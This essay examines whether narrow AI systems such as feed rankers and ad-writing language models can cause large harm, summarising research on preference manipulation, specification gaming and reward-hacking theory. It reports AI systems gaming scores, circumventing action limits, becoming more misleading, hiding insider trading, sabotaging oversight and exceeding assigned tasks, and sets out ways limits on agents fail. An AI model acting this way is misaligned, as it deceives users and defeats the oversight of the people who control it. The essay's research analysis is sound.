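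### A remedy that failed on the news

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that acts to increase future reward leaves before that reward arrives, and the next learner receives it. Context swapping returned behavior in both unit tests to nearly normal, except in a population of only 10 agents with replacement after every round, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

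Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers became more interested in the types of article they were shown, and the more the top article interested them, the more often they used the service. Population-based training, which selected only for accurate predictions of what readers would pick, made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed readers' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of reader.

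Context swapping made no significant difference to these shifts. The copies of the news service become less alike as their readers change, so the best behavior in one is no longer the best in another, and Krueger and colleagues concluded that the method doesn't suit this setting. They also stress that they built the shifts into the environment. The experiment shows that an outer loop can make those shifts faster and larger, but only when the recommender is fairly accurate. Below about 60% accuracy, the outer loop produced smaller shifts than ordinary training did. Better prediction therefore made the problem worse, contrary to a skeptic's hope that more competent systems would reduce it.

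These are early results from toy environments, and population-based training differs from a company's A/B tests, but the comparison helps show what an A/B test can detect. If a test keeps each person on the same version for a month, that version's results can benefit from the changes it has caused in those people. Reassigning everyone daily would hide most of that benefit, much as context swapping does. Companies that want to measure long-term effects have good reason to keep each person on one version.

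### Simulated changes in taste

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-authored, is the most direct simulation of his argument. It represents a person's taste as a direction on a circle. The simulated users all started near 130 degrees, and their tastes tended to shift to suit the content they expected to see. Users with tastes around 80 or 270 degrees chose more consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement from users whose tastes had moved there.

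Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender myopically and another, by reinforcement learning, to maximize long-run engagement. The long-run recommender got more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71. But when they scored the same choices by the tastes users had at the start, the long-run recommender got −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99. When they scored by the tastes users would have developed if shown random content, the scores were −1.09 and 2.01, respectively. Users of the long-run recommender engaged more and more with things they would not have wanted at the start. The myopic recommender also shifted users' tastes, though less.

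Adding both of these measures to the training objective raised the long-run recommender's score on users' original tastes from −0.08 to 6.21. Its engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, but a company that sells attention would consider it substantial.

The penalty still worked when they replaced the true rules of the simulation with a model learned from records of what users had seen and chosen, which is all that a real platform would have. But they deliberately picked a setup that rewards manipulation, and they say not every real setting will do so. The simulation shows how a system behaves once Russell's three conditions hold, but field evidence is needed to tell whether they hold on a real platform.

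### Rankers that train for return visits

On the third condition, at least, Russell's case has become stronger since 2021. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, now trains the rankers behind its home feed, search, related images and notifications. Return visits are too rare and come too late to train on directly, so the team looked for behavior within a session that predicts them, starting from 174 measurements of what users do. Among people who had been active at most one day a week, they examined what those who went on to use the service at least three days a week had done on the day before the change began. Saving images and exploring a subject in depth were good signs of more frequent use, while skimming a lot of content was often a bad sign.

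The rankers now give an image credit for what the person does afterwards, such as saving or downloading other images later in the session. They also penalize images that people open and leave almost at once. The training is therefore no longer strictly myopic, although an image gets little credit for anything that happens more than a day later. A/B tests lasting three to four weeks then select among versions of the rankers, partly by how many people come back.

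A penalty for images that people opened for less than a second improved the home feed's overall figures, but the slower outer loop's longer measurements showed that less frequent users were becoming less active. The team lowered the threshold to half a second for those users, and the trend turned positive. An outer loop that can detect when a ranker is driving people away can also detect when one is making them less likely to leave.

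One of the new rewards raised the number of sessions in which people did something meaningful by 0.36%, and the number of weekly users by about 0.1%. These small gains fit the guess in the blog post that changing people yields little compared with matching their existing tastes, but the figures don't show how much of the gain came from each.

One of the rewards does aim at something like a change in taste. It doubles the weight of training examples in which a person engages with an image unlike anything in their established interests. The share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. This deployed ranker therefore scores well partly by changing what people use the service for, and it moves them towards variety, where Russell's argument predicts narrowing. Wang and colleagues measured activity, not opinions, so they can't tell whether these people only discovered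 something they would always have liked. But the direction evidently depends on which behavior benefits a given platform, and broad tastes may be more valuable in people looking for kitchen ideas than in people looking for political news.

### Toasters and A/B tests

Christiano assumes, when he compares Facebook's newsfeed with a toaster, that what people click on today is only accidentally linked to how polarized they become later. In the exchange under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, he said he would call it steering if the feed chose its actions for their long-term effect on polarization, though he allowed that this might be a difference of degree.

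Russell denies that the link is accidental. If polarized people are easier to get clicks from, then polarizing people raises the score, and a system whose training registers that gain will get better at polarizing them. Christiano's comparison fits a ranker that optimizes only for the next click, but it fits less well once a company trains for return visits and chooses between versions based on a month of results.

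A month is still short, and Ngo's doubts about slow trials apply to anything much longer. Christiano mentioned a way around them, training a model to predict the judgment it will make a minute later. Each prediction builds on the next, so a system can learn about distant results without waiting for them. Pinterest uses a cruder version of this idea when it treats behavior in one session as a proxy for behavior over the following weeks, which works only as long as the first keeps predicting the second.

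When Christiano said that scaled-up A/B testing would steer the future, he specified tests that track effects across more users "rather than independently randomizing". That condition matters a lot for Russell's largest claims. An ordinary A/B test randomly assigns each person a version, independently of everyone else. Suppose version B makes its users angrier, and they quarrel with friends and relatives, half of whom have version A. Both groups get angrier, so the difference between them understates B's effect, and the test captures little of any increase in clicks that comes from the whole population being angrier. To measure that increase, a company would have to assign whole towns or countries to one version and wait. Ordinary tests can therefore select for changes to individual users, but effects that spread from person to person remain mostly a by-product.

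## The case that a narrow job rarely means a narrow set of actions

Russell assumes that a feed can only choose posts. The third position is that this assumption may be wrong, because a job description covers the actions the system's designers thought of, and a capable optimizer may find others. If so, a system's job is a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

### Chess on paper and chess in a room

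AI researchers call a class of problems, such as chess or driving, a domain. Arbital's *Real-world domain*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that each domain has its usual ways of acting. A robot driver steers, brakes and accelerates, even in a realistic domain with faulty sensors, burst tires and deer on the road. But if the robot ran a hedge fund and used the profits to hire a human driver, it would leave the domain of driving and enter what Arbital calls the real-world domain, where any action that works is an option.

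A domain is "rich", relative to human intelligence, if it contains too many strategies, in too irregular a pattern, for people to find all the best ones, and if people don't know enough about its workings to easily prove that a given outcome is out of reach. Tic-tac-toe meets neither condition. Chess as a formal game has far too many lines of play to search, but its rules let people prove that some outcomes are impossible. For example, a bishop that starts on a light square can never reach a dark one, however good the player is.

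A person playing chess against someone in a room isn't limited to legal chess moves. They can make faces, offer the opponent money to lose, or move a piece while nobody is looking. Nobody could write a complete list of the ways to win. Some writers on AI alignment claim that almost all real-world domains are rich in this sense, because most things in the world affect so many others.

The working version of this claim applies only to superintelligent systems. People should allow at least a one-in-three chance, on this view, that such a system has strategies they can't foresee, unless its options are about as limited as reporting which statements are provable in standard set theory. An ordinary chess engine, by contrast, outputs moves and has no representation of the room, so putting it in a tournament hall doesn't give it any new ways to win.

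### Whether limits on actions hold

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, analyze an argument that would make narrowness almost worthless as a protection. Its conclusion is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no stance on whether that is true. Their reconstruction has four premises:

1. Any attempt to specify human values fully will be imperfect.
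2. A badly specified goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because almost anything can serve as a resource.
3. Taken to the extreme, that disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on those surroundings.
4. Limits on an agent's actions will fail by default if the agent is powerful enough.

They support the last premise with four ways limits can fail. An agent could act through people, organizations or economic pressures. It could act through tools or other systems that the limits don't cover. It could interfere with whatever enforces the limits, since that is part of the same world as the agent. Or it could do something harmful that its designers hadn't foreseen, because nobody understands the world completely.

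The designers have to block all of these, because the agent needs only one to work. That makes the premise plausible for an extremely powerful agent, but it doesn't show how powerful the agent has to be. Kovarik and colleagues assume an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimization, and acknowledge that such an agent may be unachievable. An ad ranker already acts through people, in the sense that it scores only when they click, but deliberately using them to get around a limit would take something like the general reasoning Ngo has in mind.

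The argument is also hard to test. Kovarik and colleagues identify what a formal model would need, including outcomes that represent extinction and at least one realistic way around a limit. Krueger and Carroll's simulated feeds have no outcome that represents extinction, so they can't test the argument. A model with all the required features would probably be too complex to analyze, and real-world experiments might require building the dangerous system. The available evidence therefore comes from much smaller cases, in which an optimizer got past a limit that people had assumed would hold.

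### A circuit that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a harmless physical case. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but Layzell supplied only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them. An evolutionary algorithm tried out circuits on the real hardware, then kept and recombined those that scored best. A circuit scored higher for a stronger output, and higher still if its frequency was steady and close to the target. Layzell rewarded strong output even when it was only noise, because the search had failed to get started without that reward.

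Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some others produced circuits that scored well but didn't oscillate stably, because they had become radio receivers. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the circuits amplified signals from nearby computers. The signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds each measurement took, long enough for the circuits to score well. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that measured them. A few of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

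The algorithm had no model of radio waves or anything else. It succeeded through blind search, much as bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, because the hardware was sensitive to a physical effect and using that effect happened to raise the score.

But the experiment was unusually open to such surprises because Bird and Layzell had deliberately dropped the constraints engineers use to keep circuits predictable. They argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because simulated circuits can respond to their surroundings only in ways a programmer has included. An ad ranker is more like the simulation. It runs on standard chips, which engineers design so that stray signals don't affect the results, and its training changes only the numbers in a formula. The radio was also only a receiver, which raised the circuit's score but did nothing to the rest of the laboratory.

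### Permitted actions with unexpected effects

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems, many of them from the researchers who saw it. In one, researchers were training agents to control small armies in the computer game StarCraft II. Training seemed to be going well because the agents' scores kept rising. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents were leaving the area in which they had control. The game's built-in program then took over the armies and fought quite well. In this small example, the agents learned by trial and error to get past a limit by acting through another system. The researchers stopped this by changing what happened at the area's boundary.

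In another account, researchers trained a controller for an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland, where magnetic coils hold a very hot gas, or plasma, in place. The controller's task was to keep the plasma stable by adjusting the coils. It did this for two seconds, which the reactor's physicists had thought impossible, but partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists asked the researchers not to do it again in case something broke. The researchers removed those coils from the actions available to the controller and retrained it, and the new controller kept the plasma stable without the strain.

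Dharna and colleagues conclude that ordinary constraints become less reliable as optimizers become more capable. Their collection can't show how often this happens, because they chose the cases for being surprising. The reactor case also somewhat supports the opposite view, since removing an action solved the problem once the physicists noticed it.

In all three cases, the optimizer used only actions that its designers had given it. The circuit search set switches, the game agents moved their units, and the controller sent current through coils. The designers knew about all of these actions but underestimated what they could do. The cases are therefore weaker evidence for hidden actions than they first appear, and better evidence for Russell's view that a few known actions can have effects nobody planned.

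### A language model that writes ads

Companies now also give narrow jobs to language models, which can write almost anything. Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of an ad's text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe training a model called AdLlama for this job. They used past ads that differed only in their text to train a second model to predict which text had the higher click rate. They then trained AdLlama to write text that this second model scored highly, with penalties for length and for moving too far from the model they started with.

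For ten weeks in early 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an older kind of model that only imitated good ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate (about 3.3% against 3.1%) and created more versions of their ads (19.9 on average against 16.8). Jiang and colleagues describe clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to make a good training signal. Their main results cover clicks and the number of ad versions, but not whether the ads were truthful.

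A ranker can only choose among ads that already exist, so if it shows a false claim, someone else wrote it. A model that writes ads can invent a discount or a medical benefit. It optimizes the same proxy as the ranker but can choose from many more kinds of action.

AdLlama still had two important limits. Advertisers decided which of its suggestions to use, could edit them, and could run at most five versions of an ad. And the team trained it once on old data, so it never learned from responses to its own text. For future versions, Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of the model's ads back into its training and giving more weight to text that advertisers are likely to select. Training would then reward the model for winning the advertiser's approval, which now serves as a check on it.

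### Competing for customers, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training on an audience's choices makes a model less honest. Two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story. Twenty simulated people, all played by another language model, commented on the messages and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought.

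The trained models were tested on 1,024 new cases per task, and GPT-4o, a larger model, checked the messages for false or misleading claims. These results are for the second version of the training.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
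| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models became more misleading in five of the six cases, even though they were instructed to be truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. A post about a bombing gave the number of dead as 80 instead of 78.

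The increases look larger in relative terms. Qwen's social media posts contained 188.6% more disinformation, but more than 95% of them still passed the check. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, although the gain comes from Llama and the rise from Qwen.

Dishonesty and success also didn't always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no additional customers, while Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Competition for an audience can evidently make a model less honest, but how much seems to depend on the model and the task.

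Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so at least that gain wasn't just a quirk of the simulated customers. The models did their jobs less honestly, but all of the harm took the form of bad pitches, statements and posts, and the models did nothing outside those jobs.

### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

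Training a language model for a narrow job can also change what it does elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect now known as emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They also produced it by training models on incorrect answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and tested the models on 44 unrelated prompts. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer and had no bad answers to copy.

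The OpenAI team designed the scoring program in that experiment to reward wrong answers, which a company would have no reason to do. Another of the team's experiments is closer to the problem of a flawed proxy, because it studied models that had learned to cheat on the scoring of real coding tasks. These models didn't become broadly malicious, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

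The effect varies a lot from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report harmlessness scores ranging from 73 on some questions to 99 on others. They also trained models on answers people had posted online to chemistry questions. Training on the most downvoted answers led to broad misbehavior, and so did training on the most upvoted answers, to a lesser extent. Part of the cause may therefore be that almost any further training weakens a model's earlier safety training.

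Developers can substantially reduce the misbehavior that narrow training can cause. The OpenAI team found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misbehavior caused by insecure code. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training six models on an even mix of bad advice and ordinary conversation. Only one model showed significant misbehavior on unrelated questions, at a rate of 18%.

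These results show that a narrow training task doesn't guarantee narrow behavior. They matter less for a model that can't act outside its job. Even if training had made AdLlama prone to giving terrible advice about making money, it would have had little opportunity to do so while rewording a bookshop's ad, and the bookseller could have rejected the result.

### Jobs that come with tools

A language model that does an order program's job may be able to read colleagues' messages and write to its manager. Dharna and colleagues mention an experiment in which a language model acting as a stock trader in a simulated company traded on inside information and then tried to hide it. They left most such tests out of their collection because researchers design them to see whether a model will misbehave. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks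 during tests and acted on other organizations' computer systems.

Those incidents support the third position much more strongly than the radio or the reactor does, because the agents could reason generally and had tools they could use for more than the assigned task. Strict limits on access, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, are a sound remedy where the owner is willing to impose them. But owners give agents email, web browsers and the ability to run programs because these make agents more useful, and it is hard to tell from a list of permitted tools what a capable agent can do by combining them.

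### What a conventional ad ranker can find

An unlisted option is dangerous only if the system can carry it out and can discover it through training or its own reasoning. A conventional ad ranker outputs only a number for each ad, which other software uses to fill the slots, and its training can't reward actions that no version of it ever takes. The ranker can't build tools or interfere with enforcement, which are two of the four ways around a limit that Kovarik and colleagues list. It can only influence people through the ads, including in ways that nobody foresaw.

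A ranker can learn to use that kind of influence without understanding it. Suppose an advertiser draws a fake "close" button on an ad. People tap the button to get rid of the ad, each tap counts as a click, and the ranker learns to show the ad more often. Like the agents that ran off the StarCraft battlefield, the ranker scores in an unintended way through an action it was always allowed to take. For conventional rankers, then, the third position adds little to Russell's argument, because both depend on how ads and posts affect people.

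That could change if platforms adopt better optimizers. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that had to find a character called the Oracle in NetHack, a computer game set in a dungeon. Its training used a language model's judgment of what counts as progress in the game. It succeeded 40% of the time, but often without going near the Oracle. It ate a creature that causes hallucinations and waited until another monster looked like the Oracle, which the scoring program counted as success. Earlier agents trained under the same scoring rule never found this trick.

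A long record of good behavior by one ranker is therefore limited evidence about how a more capable replacement would behave. A language model that took over choosing ads might find tricks that the old ranker missed. If the platform also let it write the ads and correspond with advertisers, its job would still be advertising, but it could try anything a person could try by writing to people.

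## What a small set of actions does and does not rule out

If an optimizer never acts outside its assigned job, a result from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, limits what it can do, however clever it is. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called this result the law of requisite variety in his 1956 textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*.

### Precision and force

Ashby explains the law as a game on a table of outcomes. One player, D for disturbance, chooses a row. The other, R for regulator, sees that choice and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. R wants as few different outcomes as possible. If no column contains the same outcome twice, R has to switch to a new column for every row just to keep the outcome the same, and sooner or later the columns run out. So with r rows and c columns, R can't get the number of different outcomes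 below r/c. In logarithms, the law is

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(actions),

where V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities.

Suppose a program has to keep a share's price steady and can only buy or sell 1,000 shares at a time. If 16 different shocks can hit the price, and each action leads to a different price after each shock, at least eight final prices are possible. Better software can't lower that minimum, because it follows from the number of shocks and actions.

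Ashby's law gives the skeptics a better argument than the claim that few actions can do little. The hypothetical police program has to keep its score high while people check it through surveys, hotlines and newspaper investigations. If each check needs a different response, a program that can only move patrol cars will be unable to counter them all. Ngo reaches a similar conclusion from the program's lack of general reasoning, but Ashby's law would apply even to a program that reasoned extremely well.

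The law of requisite variety doesn't apply if one action works against many disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement. These two actions are normally enough for it to find food and escape poisons in quite a complex environment.

Having few options also matters less when choices can build on each other. Ashby imagines searching the visible universe for one atom out of about 10^73. Checking a million atoms a second would be hopeless, but halving the number of candidates every second would take just over four minutes. A controller with two options can therefore steer very precisely if it has enough time and can correct disturbances as fast as they arrive.

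The law covers the number of outcomes but not their size, which is its most important gap for the question of catastrophe. Ashby treats size separately, in a chapter on amplifiers, which are devices that emit a lot of something when they receive a little. Most of them use the small input to control the flow from a large reservoir, as a floodgate does. Having few actions makes control coarse, but it doesn't limit the size of the reservoir.

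### Launch or wait

A hypothetical program reads a country's early-warning sensors and, at each alarm, either launches nuclear missiles or waits. It has only two actions, but launching would start a nuclear war. By Ashby's standard it is a terrible regulator, since it can't respond to a doubtful alarm by telephoning someone or checking again.

A fairly ordinary flaw in its proxy could lead it to launch. Suppose its designers train it on simulated alarms, half of which are real attacks, and score it by the percentage it gets right. One pattern of signals is 100 times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm, so launching on that pattern is right about 99% of the time in training. If only one in a million actual alarms is a real attack, launching on it is right about once in 10,000 times. The program could make this mistake without planning, deceiving anyone or understanding what a missile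 is.

A skeptic can reply that people guard controls like this one with codes, locks and officers who have to agree, and that no sensible government would connect the program directly to the missiles. This objection is strong for any action whose large effects are obvious in advance, although safeguards take time, and a short warning is the best excuse for removing them.

Safeguards on individual actions offer much weaker protection when each action looks harmless on its own. For example, a platform does not require two people to approve each shoe ad, as a missile launch requires two officers to turn their keys. A program that places market orders is an intermediate case, because whoever sets its safeguard has to know the state of the market as well as the size of the order.

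### Acting at random and optimizing at random

Marklund and colleagues offer a more general model of how a system could do enormous damage by following a policy that was always available to it. The environment determines how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome. People value outcomes according to a true reward function, r*, but the system maximizes a proxy, r̂.

Marklund and colleagues call an average reward catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, V†, which they set somewhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. V₀ is the best average true reward a system can get if it knows nothing about its environment or about what people want, like an untrained neural network. V̄ is the best average true reward a system can get if it knows its environment perfectly but optimizes a score unrelated to what people want, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that reward. Roughly, a catastrophe is a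 result so bad that people would have been better off if the system had acted with no knowledge at all.

How much a humanoid robot can change the world depends on how capably it chooses its movements. Without training, it falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random function of its camera images would do everything in its power to produce the highest-scoring images, and the world that produces them may look nothing like the present one.

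A smaller example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose a system has 1,000 policies, of which 999 lead to the same benign outcome and one leads to ruin. If it picks a policy at random, it is safe 99.9% of the time. Now suppose it knows where every policy leads, and somebody gives each of the two outcomes a random score. Half the time ruin gets the higher score, and the system chooses the one policy that leads to it. With a true reward of 1 for the benign outcome and 0 for ruin, V₀ is 0.999. V̄ and σ̄ are both 0.5, provided that whoever writes the score doesn't know beforehand which outcome is good. The threshold can then be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.999.

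The gap widens if there are more ways for things to go wrong. If 991 of 1,000 policies lead to the benign outcome and the other nine lead to nine different disasters, acting at random is still safe 99.1% of the time, but a random score now ranks some disaster first nine times out of ten. The large number of harmless policies protects a system that acts at random but not a strong optimizer, which needs only one policy that reaches the outcome it scores highest.

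Marklund and colleagues don't study breadth, so anything their model implies about narrow systems is an inference. Narrowing the system helps if it removes the ruinous policy, since no score can then produce ruin. Even random narrowing usually does this. If somebody keeps ten of the original 1,000 policies at random, the ruinous one survives only 1% of the time. But if it does survive, optimizing a random score still ends in ruin half the time, and acting at random now has a 10% chance of ruin instead of 0.1%. Companies also choose a system's actions for their usefulness, not at random, so they give rankers and order programs actions that affect people and prices.

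### How much a safe score has to contain

Their main theorem concerns how much designers would have to communicate about what people want before a very capable system could safely optimize the result. If optimizing the proxy is to produce an average true reward of at least V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ [1 / sup p_att(o)] × d_KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2)).

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward function r* and the proxy r̂, or the number of bits of information r̂ contains about r*. On the right, p_att(o) is the attainability of an outcome o, the chance that a fully informed system could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. "Sup" picks out the most attainable outcome. Bern(p) is the distribution of a coin flip that lands heads with probability p, and d_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from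 another.

If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, the divergence is about four bits. If some outcome is nearly always attainable, the bound is also about four bits, which is trivial. If even the most attainable outcome has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being possible, the bound is about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. The bound grows because any one good outcome will probably turn out to be impossible, so a safe score also has to rank a second choice correctly, and a third, and so on down a very long list.

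Marklund and colleagues apply this to an AI agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Fully describing one outcome might take terabytes of data, and the list of backups might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. Taken literally, this means that learning a blackout in Ohio is bad would provide no information about a blackout in Texas. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same reward, and it uses the chance that at least one outcome in a group is attainable instead of the chance for a single outcome. Marklund and colleagues expect the bound to stay enormous because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. The bound depends heavily on this correlation. Suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with a one-in-1,000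 chance of being attainable. If they are all possible or all impossible together, the multiplier in the bound is 1,000. If the chances are independent, at least one outcome is attainable 63% of the time, and the multiplier falls to about 1.6.

Both theorems also assume that what is attainable is unrelated to what people value. This seems to be the most doubtful assumption for narrow systems, because guards are meant to create such a connection. Locking the launch button, or giving a ranker access only to ad slots, makes the outcomes within reach safer than average. The theorems therefore apply when nobody has limited the system with its dangers in mind, and they don't refute the view that narrowness limits harm. In the case they cover, a limit could even make a safe score harder to write. If it halves the number of outcomes within reach, and the designers don't know which half is left, each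 outcome's attainability halves and the bound doubles.

### Weak optimization of a flawed score

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers can communicate, some proxy and some optimization pressure above zero will beat choosing a policy blindly, as long as some of the policies that could be chosen blindly really are better than others. In their model, a system of limited capability starts from a blind choice among policies and shifts towards those with high proxy scores, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. It multiplies its initial chance of choosing each policy by e raised to the power of λ times the policy's proxy score, where λ sets the optimization pressure, then rescales the chances so that they add up to one.

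For example, suppose that of 1,000 policies, 499 do nothing useful and have a true reward of 0, 500 are useful and have a true reward of 1, and one is ruinous and has a true reward of −1. The proxy scores the other 999 correctly but gives the ruinous policy a 2.

| Optimization pressure (λ) | Chance of a useful policy | Chance of ruin | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
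| 2 | 87.0% | 1.3% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 2.2% | 97.8% | −0.96 |

Some optimization pressure is very useful here, but too much is disastrous. The threshold depends on how bad ruin is. If ruin had a true reward of −100, the average true reward at a pressure of 2 would be about −0.4, compared with 0.4 for acting at random, and only much gentler pressure would be worth using.

The system has the same 1,000 policies in every row of the table, so a platform that installs a much better ranker moves down the table without gaining any new actions. The theorem proves only that a good combination of proxy and pressure exists, not where to stop. Marklund and colleagues also assume that the designers set the score permanently before the system learns about its environment. Advertising platforms revise theirs continually, which Marklund and colleagues suggest as one possible remedy.

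### Two railway switches

A system with even fewer possible actions can still cause a disaster. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. Each train can go straight or turn, so there are four possible states. Turning slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash.

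| State | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four states, but it ranks the crash highest. If the four states start out equally likely and the exponential weighting is the same as before, the chance of a crash is 25% at zero pressure, 70% at a pressure of 10 and 99% at 50.

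Cross and colleagues imagine that researchers test an agent before using it and accept it if its values differ from people's in no more than a fraction β of all states. If people rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic agent can pass whenever β is at least 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states. With four states, this threshold is 1/4. Below the threshold, even one disagreement is too many, so only an agent with exactly the right values passes. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 states, so the test would have to detect a single disagreement among about a million. If people do rate some states as perfect, and their ratings take at least three different values, a catastrophic agent has to be wrong about all the perfect states and one more.

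This is good evidence that limiting an agent to one simple kind of action doesn't make a flawed score safe. But the example also shows how effective a guard can be. A mechanical lock that prevents both switches from turning at once removes the crash from the table, and the same agent with the same bad values then sends both trains straight on. The railway doesn't need a list of every dangerous state among the million, because one rule against sending two trains onto the same piece of track covers a huge number of them. It is much less clear whether a similar rule could protect people from an ad ranker, since nobody can define a harmful sequence of ads as precisely as a collision.

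Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that catastrophic proxies can exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with what people want.

Adding more measures to the score doesn't remove the problem. In another of the paper's examples, an agent running a restaurant is scored on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, the only two things its owners care about. It can still sacrifice satisfaction completely if its score weights the two differently than the owners do. A platform that scores its ranker on clicks and user surveys could have the same problem.

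### Few actions, many policies

A proxy is "hackable" if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true objective. Skalse and colleagues proved that hackability can depend on whether a system chooses from a finite list of policies or from a continuous range. For almost any finite list, some proxy ranks the policies differently from the true objective without reversing any pair, although it may rank some unequal policies as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates these results and corrects the one about finite lists by excluding a special case in which the policies lie along a single line, in a certain mathematical sense.

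When policies form a continuous range, a proxy avoids reversals only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does or scores all policies the same. Two actions are enough to create such a range. For example, a feed that can show only cooking or politics can show politics 60% of the time, 60.1% of the time, or at any other rate. The result therefore still applies if a system's actions are reduced from 1,000 to two.

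Limiting the set of policies a system can choose from might prevent reversals, in which the measure prefers the policy with less true reward. An A/B test that compares five versions of a ranker chooses from a finite list, so it could in principle use a simplified measure that never prefers the worse version, though that measure may be hard to find. The existence of a reversal also doesn't show that it matters, because the two policies may differ by a trivial amount of true reward.

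### Experiments on finer control and stronger optimizers

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran an early experiment that varied how precisely a system could act. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated tasks: controlling cars, setting pandemic rules, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game.

In one traffic task, the agent could only speed up or slow down the cars it controlled. The proxy it optimized was average speed, but the true objective was a short commute for everyone, without too much acceleration. Small neural networks learned to merge cars onto a highway, but larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp and never merge. This raised the average speed because the cars on the highway, which outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down, but it left the people on the ramp stuck.

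Pan and colleagues tested finer control by rounding the agent's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps while keeping the network the same size. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. The agent had more options but no new kind of action, so this result from a single task is evidence about precision within a narrow system.

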